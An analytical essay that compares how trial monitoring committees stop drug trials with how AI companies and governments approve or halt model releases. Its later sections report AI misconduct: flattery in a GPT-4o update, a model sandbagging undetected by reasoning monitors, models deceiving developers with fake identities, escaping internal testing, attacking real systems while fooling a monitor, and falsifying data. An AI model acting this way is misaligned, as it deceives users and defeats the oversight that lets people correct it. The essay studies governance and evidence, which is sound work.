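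Continuing PROWESS to its planned end probably wouldn't have changed much. When it stopped, the trial had already enrolled three-quarters of its planned patients and recorded 469 deaths. If the drug had made no difference to the remaining 590 patients, the trial would still have had about an 80% chance of ending in a significant result, by the conditional power formula. The estimated benefit would have been smaller, but the drug would most likely still have reached the market.

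So the committee's decision to stop early seems defensible, and was at most a small part of the problem. Either PROWESS was an unlucky false positive, or the drug helped in 2000 and stopped helping as hospitals got better at treating sepsis. The decision to rely on one trial was weaker, because the advisers were evenly divided and the benefit had appeared only after the protocol changed. A prompt second trial might have saved most of those ten years, but such a trial is hard to run once a drug is on sale as a lifesaver, because many doctors won't give their patients a placebo.

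### Early benefits that disappeared

Two committees saw striking early benefits and rightly let their trials continue. The first trial was AML12, which the UK's Medical Research Council ran in younger patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, partly to test whether to add a fifth course of chemotherapy to the usual four. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) describes what the monitoring committee saw.

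| Analysis | Hazard ratio for death with the fifth course | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First review, 1998 | 0.47 | 0.29 to 0.77 |
| Second review, 1998 | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.80 |
| Preliminary results, 1,078 patients | 1.09 | 0.87 to 1.37 |

The p-values at the two reviews were 0.003 and 0.002. The members still didn't recommend stopping, mainly because they found it implausible that one more course of similar treatment could halve the death rate. Wheatley and Clayton looked for a medical explanation, such as a change in the type of patient joining, and found none. The most likely explanation is chance. *Attempts to optimize induction and consolidation treatment in acute myeloid leukemia*, by Burnett, Hills and colleagues, reported in the final results that the fifth course didn't improve survival and might harm older patients.

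Wheatley and Clayton conclude that committees shouldn't use fixed rules based on a p-value, but the numbers support only a narrower conclusion, against fixed rules with a low threshold at early reviews. The width of the confidence intervals implies about 65 deaths at the first review and 110 at the second, compared with about 300 in the preliminary results, and z was close to 3 both times. Pocock's rule, which has a threshold of 2.41, would have stopped the comparison at the first review. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have required a z of about 4.6 at the first review and 3.5 at the second, so the trial would have continued without anyone having to decide what was plausible.

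Judging a result by its plausibility can also mislead a committee. In their letter, Korn, Freidlin and Mooney describe a trial that combined chemotherapy with radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus and stopped recruiting after only 90 patients with usable data. Three years later, 30% of the patients who had both treatments were alive, compared with none of those who had radiotherapy alone. The result fits the other trials of the same combination, even though it looks too good to be true. A committee that refused to believe large effects would have kept assigning patients to radiotherapy alone.

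The other case is clofibrate, one of the cholesterol-lowering drugs in the Coronary Drug Project. In the first few years, the difference in deaths between clofibrate and placebo passed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (z = 1.96) in clofibrate's favor more than once. The committee knew that it was checking the data often and comparing several drugs with the same placebo group, so it expected a few false alarms and let the trial continue. After five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate and 20.9% of those on placebo had died. If the committee had stopped the trial early, doctors would probably have given the drug to millions of people. A later World Health Organization trial, in healthy men with high cholesterol, found more deaths with clofibrate than without it.

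Waiting causes deaths when a benefit is real, though it looks wise in these cases because the benefits disappeared. *Equipoise lost in pancreatic cancer*, a 2026 commentary, argues that some cancer trials now analyze their interim data too late. In the pancreatic cancer trial RASolute-302, the first interim analysis came 16 months after the trial opened, when every patient had already enrolled, and the commentary raises the possibility of an earlier analysis.

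It also cites a review of 18 trials backed by the US National Cancer Institute that stopped early for benefit. In 17 of them, the final analysis gave a similar or only modestly smaller effect. This is only partly reassuring, because the final analysis includes the same early data that led to the stop.

### Aducanumab

Mistakes about futility are harder to detect, because a company normally abandons a drug after its trial stops. An exception is aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen began two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in which 3,285 patients received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 18 months. The endpoint was a score of memory and everyday functioning.

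*Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) explains the futility rule. When about half the patients in each trial had reached 18 months, statisticians would calculate each trial's conditional power, and a value below 20% would allow stopping. Biogen's plan assumed that the drug would have the same effect in both trials from then on, and estimated that effect from their combined data. This makes sense for identical trials, because the combined estimate is less noisy.

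The analysis used data up to December 2018, from 1,748 patients according to Practical Neurology's *Aducanumab Reduced Clinical Decline in Alzheimer’s Disease*. The two trials pointed in opposite directions:

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decline on the high dose, compared with placebo | 18% less | 15% more |
| Conditional power, combined trend | 12% | 0% |
| Conditional power, the trial's own trend | 59% | 0% |

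An 18% benefit and a 15% harm average out to almost nothing, so the calculation for EMERGE in effect assumed that the drug would have almost no effect in the second half of the trial. The 59% conditional power implies that z was about 1.5 at the interim analysis. If the rest of the trial had shown the effect Biogen planned for, conditional power would have been about 85%.

Both trials met the rule, and the committee recommended stopping them. Biogen (2019) announced the decision on 21 March. More results had come in by then, and when the company analysed them, the advantage in EMERGE had grown to 22% and was statistically significant (p = 0.012). The disadvantage in ENGAGE had shrunk to 2%. Biogen attributed the difference to a dose increase that many patients received partway through, which had reached more people in EMERGE because that trial started later. In June 2019, FDA told Biogen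 that it would have been better not to declare the trials futile. Four months later, the company announced that it would apply for approval.

Gallo and Roychoudhury don't claim to know whether the committee was wrong, since they haven't seen everything it saw. But they point out that the committee stopped EMERGE when it was on course to succeed, which is almost the reverse of a normal futility stop. They also calculate that, under the rule, each trial has a 4.6% chance of falling below 20% by mistake if the drug works as planned in both. If the drug works in one trial and does nothing in the other, the chance of mistakenly stopping the trial where it works rises to 17%.

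On this evidence, stopping EMERGE looks like a wrong call, although most of the fault lies with the rule. The members knew that the results disagreed, and checking the assumption behind the 12% would have shown that it no longer held. The rule allowed a stop but didn't require one, so the committee could have recommended ending ENGAGE and looking at EMERGE again a few months later. This would have added little risk to patients, since Biogen said that safety wasn't the reason for stopping.

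EMERGE did not settle whether aducanumab works. In November 2020, ten of FDA's eleven outside advisers voted against treating the trial as the main evidence of benefit, and the other was uncertain. FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through a route that let it rely on the removal of amyloid, and required a new trial to confirm the benefit. In January 2024, Biogen moved its resources to a newer antibody, lecanemab (Biogen, 2024). Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen discontinues development and sales of aducanumab for AD* reports that the company also ended the confirmatory trial. Lecanemab showed a modest benefit in a completed trial, so the EMERGE result may well have been real, but without the confirmatory trial nobody is likely to find out.

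Some researchers blamed futility analysis itself. Paul Aisen, who runs Alzheimer's trials, called it a "statistical misadventure" in a 2019 talk. Gallo and Roychoudhury reply that never stopping a trial for futility means asking patients to keep taking a drug however bad its results are. A more cautious threshold and a requirement to check the analysis's assumptions would have addressed most of the problems here.

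### ADAPT

The Alzheimer's Disease Anti-inflammatory Prevention Trial (ADAPT) stopped in December 2004 because of a safety concern raised outside the trial. It tested whether either of two painkillers, celecoxib and naproxen, could prevent dementia. Its 2,528 participants were aged 70 or over, fairly healthy, and had a close relative with dementia. The National Institute on Aging, part of NIH, funded the trial.

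On 17 December, eleven weeks after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, the drug in the VIGOR trial, researchers announced that a trial of celecoxib for preventing bowel polyps had stopped. The drug had more than doubled the risk of serious heart problems and strokes. ADAPT used the same dose of celecoxib. Its steering committee suspended both celecoxib and naproxen that day, although nobody had reported a problem with naproxen.

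Three days later, NIH announced that people taking naproxen in ADAPT seemed to be having more heart attacks and strokes, and FDA issued a warning. Naproxen is a common painkiller that many people buy without a prescription, so the story made front pages and worried patients rang their doctors. In *ADAPT*, the cardiologist Steven Nissen (2006) recalls telling an FDA hearing that the warning was "the medical equivalent of yelling 'fire' in a crowded auditorium".

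The numbers came out almost two years later, in the ADAPT Research Group's *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events in the Randomized, Controlled Alzheimer's Disease Anti-Inflammatory Prevention Trial* (2006):

| | Celecoxib | Naproxen | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants followed | 717 | 713 | 1,070 |
| Heart attack, stroke or death from either kind of disease | 17 | 23 | 22 |
| The same, plus heart failure and minor strokes | 28 | 40 | 37 |

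On the first measure, which is close to the standard one, the hazard ratio for naproxen was 1.57 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). On the wider measure it was 1.63 (confidence interval 1.04 to 2.55, z about 2.1). The investigators chose these measures only after the trial had stopped. These results would not have come close to crossing an O'Brien-Fleming stopping boundary. Celecoxib, the drug that had caused the alarm, looked little different from placebo.

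Accounts differ on who decided to stop the trial. The investigators write that the steering committee voted to stop it after consulting the National Institute on Aging and the chair of the monitoring committee. Nissen writes that NIH officials looked at the results and stopped the trial themselves. In both accounts, the trial stopped without a scheduled review and recommendation by the full monitoring committee. The funder had easy access to the results because one of its officials was a nonvoting member of the monitoring committee.

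Suspending celecoxib was reasonable, since evidence from another trial counts and the participants were healthy people with little to gain. FDA halted all prevention trials of the drug six days later anyway. Suspending naproxen is much harder to defend. The investigators admit that their own data wouldn't normally have justified it. They explain that continuing with naproxen alone would have implied it was safer than celecoxib, which they couldn't show. They could have told the participants that they couldn't show this and asked whether they wanted to continue.

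Later evidence mostly favors naproxen. Nissen cites a review of 23 studies that put the relative risk of heart problems on naproxen at 0.97. In 2016, he and his colleagues reported a trial of about 24,000 arthritis patients in which celecoxib, mostly at a lower dose than in ADAPT, caused no more heart problems than naproxen. That trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show that either drug was harmless.

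The early stop also compromised ADAPT's test of its original question, whether either drug delays dementia. Participants had been in the trial for a median of about two years, and the investigators had planned for up to seven. *A Path Toward Precision Medicine for Neuroinflammatory Mechanisms in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that ADAPT found no support for such a delay, and that other prevention studies in healthy people were also negative. So the participants probably didn't lose an effective treatment, but the people who stopped the trial couldn't have known that.

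### Gaps in the record

These cases can't show how often committees are wrong. Nobody keeps a register of their recommendations, and the most common one, to continue as designed, rarely gets publicity. Wheatley and Clayton wrote about AML12 because the early results were striking. There may be hundreds of trials in which a committee saw a smaller early benefit and waited, rightly or wrongly, without anyone outside hearing of it.

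Published reports also leave out much of what happened. Sponsors rarely publish the minutes of closed sessions, even after the trial. Bassler and colleagues studied 91 stopped trials and found no mention in the reports of 22 of whether there was a monitoring committee. For 49 of the 64 trials that did have one, the reports omitted whether its members knew which arm was which. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline on reporting trials, recommends that reports state why a trial stopped early, who decided, and what part the funder played. If the ADAPT investigators and NIH had agreed on such a statement in 2004, Nissen would have had less to dispute.

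Stopping a trial creates the biggest gap in the evidence, because it ends the collection of the data that would test the decision. Other teams can fill the gap only by running a similar trial. Bassler and colleagues identified 217 trials stopped early for benefit, but couldn't find a matching trial to compare for 126 of them. *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial* sets out a plan to follow up 210 stopped trials and ask other investigators why they started, continued or abandoned similar ones. Investigators who continue a similar trial implicitly disagree that giving patients the control treatment had become unethical.

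False stops are harder to document than false goes. Xigris was on sale for ten years, which gave regulators a reason to ask for another trial and Lilly a reason to pay for it. When a committee wrongly stops a trial for harm or futility, the drug is usually abandoned, and companies have little reason to test it again. The published cases may therefore underrepresent false stops relative to false goes.

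## Who can stop an AI release today

A drug company can't sell a new drug without a regulator's permission, whatever the monitoring committee advised during the trials. In the United States, an AI company can release a new model without asking anyone. Release depends mainly on the company's own procedure, and the leading companies differ in who recommends, who decides and who can overrule the decision.

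| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company |
| Anthropic | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Nobody directly, though a trust can replace most of the board |
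| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Internal review councils | Nobody outside Google |

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the most detailed public procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. The procedure before a release runs as follows:

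1. Staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has reached a threshold. It can ask for slower and more expensive evidence first, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
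3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk.

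The group weighs the test scores with everything else it knows, including how good the tests are, much as a monitoring committee may let a trial continue after its results cross a stopping boundary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a shorter document that the company published in May 2026 to satisfy regulators, adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is sensible when a test shows only what a model did on the day and a more skilled user might get more from it later.

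The Safety Advisory Group is weaker than a trial's monitoring committee. Altman or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. A drug company also appoints its monitoring committee, but the members normally work elsewhere. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so company leaders can decide without waiting for its advice.

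OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if another company releases a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker protection. It must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This has some logic, since holding back one model achieves less when a similar one is already available. But the least careful company can then influence OpenAI's standard, and OpenAI's own leaders judge whether the conditions are met.

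### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected to the change, so OpenAI made them several promises.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI (2025), the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within the company's risk thresholds. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. In these matters, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable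 AI benefits all of humanity, and not what shareholders would earn.

This is close to a veto, because the company's executives can't override it. It is also broader than a rule tied to test thresholds, which would require a committee to approve a model that passed every test, even if the model worried everyone who had used it.

This power has gaps, though. The nonprofit can change the committee's authority, and for a material change it only has to notify California in advance, not get its consent. The contract isn't public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how far the approval right extends. OpenAI's published procedure is also out of date. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of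 the Preparedness Framework for how the company decides on releases. That appendix predates the memorandum, and it gives the committee the right to review decisions and demand information but leaves any reversal to the full board.

### Members, overlap and staff

OpenAI (2024) set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its four members. He left in September, when Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were then Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

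Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, as the memorandum requires of the chair. He can attend the company's board meetings and gets the same information as its directors. But if executives don't tell the directors about a problem, he won't learn of it this way, and he would have to know enough to ask.

In the summer of 2026, all the other directors of the nonprofit were also directors of the company. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards that July, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the memorandum gives better protection than earlier plans did, but says of the shared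 directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano and put him on the safety committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Until 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he later evaluated models for the US government. He keeps his government post but will not take part there in model evaluations or anything involving OpenAI. Trial guidance tolerates ties like his old job at OpenAI. The committee badly needed someone who could read a safety report critically, and such people are hard to find among those who have never worked for one of the AI companies.

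The shortage of staff may matter more than the overlap. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that OpenAI's nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money. Members of both this committee and a trial's monitoring committee work part-time, but the trial's committee has an independent statistician, while OpenAI's appears to depend on analysis by the company it oversees.

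The nonprofit could probably get the staff, research access and models it reasonably needs if it wanted to, because the memorandum obliges the company to provide them free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, but nearly all the directors who would decide also sit on the company's board. When asked in court about the nonprofit's safety researchers, Taylor said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit makes grants.

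### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its chief executive a similar role. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards models need as they become more dangerous. Under the May 2025 version, staff reported on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, decided whether to release it. Before a release, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need the agreement of either. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around regular public reports on the risks of its models.

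The trust is the unusual part of Anthropic's structure. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who appoint and can remove four of the seven directors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

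Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus for the share sale didn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board. The trust could presumably still stop a release by replacing directors until the board was willing to overrule the chief executive. That would be slow, and the trustees would first have to know that a release was coming and why it was dangerous.

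OpenAI's history suggests that the power to replace people is a poor substitute for the power to stop a release. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the board wasn't trying to stop a model. But a trustee at Anthropic who is worried about one release will remember what happened, and may decide that stopping it isn't worth a fight over the whole company. A narrow power to delay a model for a month would be much easier to use.

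Google DeepMind keeps the whole decision inside Google, with no equivalent of OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust. Its Frontier Safety Framework lists critical capability levels, which work roughly like OpenAI's thresholds. Under the September 2025 version, a model that has reached one of these levels can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An earlier version named several internal councils that might do this. This separates the people who build a model from the people who approve it, which is an advantage over a decision by one executive, although both groups work for the same company.

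### An outsider who can disagree

Companies also invite outside experts to check their work. In a November 2026 review, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, said Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The disagreement was serious because a company whose models help build their successors has less time to notice a problem in each one.

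METR could publish its view, but it couldn't delay a model. It also depended on Anthropic for evidence. For a related assessment that month, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence.

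The monitoring board that objected to AstraZeneca's vaccine announcement could take its complaint to the government, but a reviewer of an AI company's risk report has no agency that is expected to act on a complaint before the next release.

### What governments can do

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and the part outside evaluators played in it, but they don't need any official's approval for the model. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

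SB 53 holds a company to whatever framework it publishes, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI did this with its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that counts under the law. The newer framework leaves out some commitments in the older Preparedness Framework, including the one to halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold. The older framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers in some circumstances, while the newer one says that it "may" consult them. OpenAI says in the newer framework that it still uses both, and that the older one covers practices that go beyond the law. Even if that is true, California will find it harder to penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking a promise that appears only in the older framework.

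The European Union asks for more before a release. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs has to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, assess each of its most capable models against that level, and release a model only if its risk is acceptable. The company also sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining its reasoning. OpenAI's version of this includes the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which is useful to record before anyone has a reason to deny them. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the process for Europe.

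The company still decides whether to release a model. The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it before the release. After the release, the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and to fine it for refusing. This power is stronger than California's. It would work on a model that people use through the company's servers, but it would do little about one released as a file, because people would already have copies.

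The US government has also intervened without a formal procedure. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its most capable model at the time, and cleared it in July. Such a request is hard to ignore, especially for a company with a Pentagon contract, so in practice it may work like a temporary veto. But officials can make a request without publishing a threshold or stating a standard of evidence, and another administration might never make one. The company also has nobody to appeal to if the officials are wrong.

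### Releases that went ahead despite doubts

In the earliest known case, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India in late 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases, but it hadn't approved the test. The *New York Times* reported this in June 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small test had mixed in results from an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed it.

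The test was small, and there is no sign that it seriously harmed anyone. The safety board failed because Microsoft already had the model and could start the test without the board's approval. A board's approval protects people only if engineers can't switch a model on without it, or at least expect trouble if they try. Microsoft may have thought that a small test didn't count as a release. If so, the rules should have set the number of users at which a test becomes a release.

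The second case is better documented, because OpenAI published a candid account. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. Automated tests before the launch had looked good, and a sample of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had only their impressions to weigh against the good results, and it chose to launch. It began withdrawing the update three days later and admitted that launching it had been the wrong call.

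This was a false go. The comparison among users was close to a randomised trial, but it measured whether people liked the model, and people like flattery. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial revealed a similar mistake, in which doctors trusted two drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. OpenAI later promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the numbers looked good. The rule is good, but a tester's doubt is easy to dismiss the day before a launch, and the same executives still make the decision.

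GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 18 August it paused some of its model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the pause with Anthropic's insistence that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the new caution to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which OpenAI models had broken out of internal testing and into another company's systems. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold, and OpenAI released it on 3 September.

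The Preparedness Framework listed no safeguards for a Critical model, although OpenAI had written in 2025 that it would update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was therefore improvising safeguards when it needed them. The complaint seems fair. OpenAI's decision might have been right, but the company was choosing the standard while it had a finished model waiting, which a trial's charter exists to prevent.

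OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch makes a reasonable case for Astra itself. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6. It was also harder to trick into helping with an attack. OpenAI added monitoring for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools for a customer.

The same document reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When researchers told it to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without being caught. OpenAI notes that most of these results come from experiments in which it told the model to evade the monitors. Even so, the results slightly weaken the case that Astra behaves better, since some of the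 evidence for that comes from monitoring it.

About three and a half weeks after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For example, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result hard to interpret, but the institute's researchers still found it concerning. The two sets of tests used different tasks, so both could be accurate. A release committee would have wanted to see both before 3 September. OpenAI's overview doesn't identify who approved the launch or mention whether the safety committee reviewed it.

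### Releases that somebody stopped

Kolter gave the only public account of how the safety committee uses its power when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed a release. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back.

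The committee reviews releases and has delayed some of them. The informal delays may be more useful than the formal ones, because the committee can request more data without accusing anyone.

It is hard to conclude much more from the testimony because Kolter didn't give the public enough detail to work out which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything very expensive. OpenAI was also defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, so it had an interest in showing that the nonprofit's oversight worked. The testimony could still be true, and two formal delays are better evidence than a power that nobody has used.

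The clearest example of a stopped release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking first. The decision came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. OpenAI kept the underlying model to build on and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, the company said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

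It isn't clear who made the decision. Jain explained it to the press, but under the framework it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, unless the safety committee stepped in. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that the company acted on its own. He gives OpenAI credit for stopping but argues that it shouldn't have been OpenAI's decision. AI companies earn more when they have the best model on the market, and a company that is behind has even more reason to hurry. He wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release.

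Some people suspected that OpenAI had shelved the model for publicity, to make its technology look powerful. Jackson thinks this unlikely, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of dangerous models. A company seeking publicity could also have found it without cancelling a product a few weeks before launch.

OpenAI's restraint in September is evidence that its leaders will stop a model when their own tests go badly and safety staff object. A veto is for cases where leaders have seen the same evidence and want to go ahead anyway. There is no public case of the safety committee halting a release over Altman's objection, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it could.

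## Where the comparison between trials and AI releases holds and where it fails

A committee that could overrule a chief executive would still need to know when to do it. Monitoring committees have a rough answer for trials, because they can compare a count of deaths with a stopping boundary. The argument for doing the same with AI releases has six premises:

1. A committee can count the evidence about a model's safety.
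2. The tests resemble real use.
3. The model that people use is the same one that the company tested.
4. The model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.
5. The check comes before the harm.
6. The company can undo a wrong decision.

If all six premises were true, a committee should be able to judge a model about as well as a monitoring committee judges a drug. Even trials don't satisfy them perfectly. Lilly, for example, changed how it made Xigris partway through PROWESS. AI releases satisfy most of them less well than trials do, though companies can often narrow the gap.

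### Counting failures

Testers count failures before a release because there are no customers to count yet. They give the model a task, record whether it did something it shouldn't have, and repeat this thousands of times. The best possible result is no failures, and the rule of three, a formula from drug safety, gives the strongest conclusion a committee can draw from it.

Suppose the model fails each run with probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher failure rate would make n clean runs even less likely. For small p, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

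Three thousand clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. If customers give the released model 10 million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take three million clean runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule behind these figures back to 1975 in the medical literature and explains that regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

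The formula is valid only if the runs are independent. A set of 3,000 runs may be 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the testers have only 30 observations, and the limit is about 1 in 10.

Someone also has to notice the failures for them to be counted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who read that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a monitor catches only half of a model's failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 runs with no detected failures is 1 in 500. Some monitors do much worse. Anthropic ran one of its own monitors on the record of a test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written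 that the systems were simulated. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

Finally, the limit holds only for the conditions tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified the data. In 20,000 runs with instructions that explained the harm false data would do, Astra falsified nothing, which puts the limit at about 1 in 6,700. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, it falsified data 17 times, or in about 1 run in 590. The first result was correct, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to users who don't explain why accuracy matters.

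### The missing control arm

Most models fail some of the time, so a committee needs a baseline to compare the number of failures with. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes the same problem in a study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller. The researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, they could rule out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 to have liver problems even if the drug was harmless, so they added a control group of similar size. Without it, they couldn't have told whether 20 cases meant that the drug was harmful.

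An AI model has no obvious placebo, so the usual substitute is the company's previous model. OpenAI, for example, compared Astra with GPT-5.6. It took 54,218 tasks that employees had already given its coding tool, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each model write a replacement. Another model simulated the software tools, so the test couldn't damage real systems. A monitor then graded each result from 0 to 4. Grade 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

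Astra received a grade of 3 or higher on 34 tasks and GPT-5.6 on 73. The rough formula for comparing deaths in a trial gives a z of about 3.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received a 4, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on Astra's rate of 4s at about 1 in 18,000 tasks. Both models faced identical tasks, which is an advantage over a trial, where no two patients are identical.

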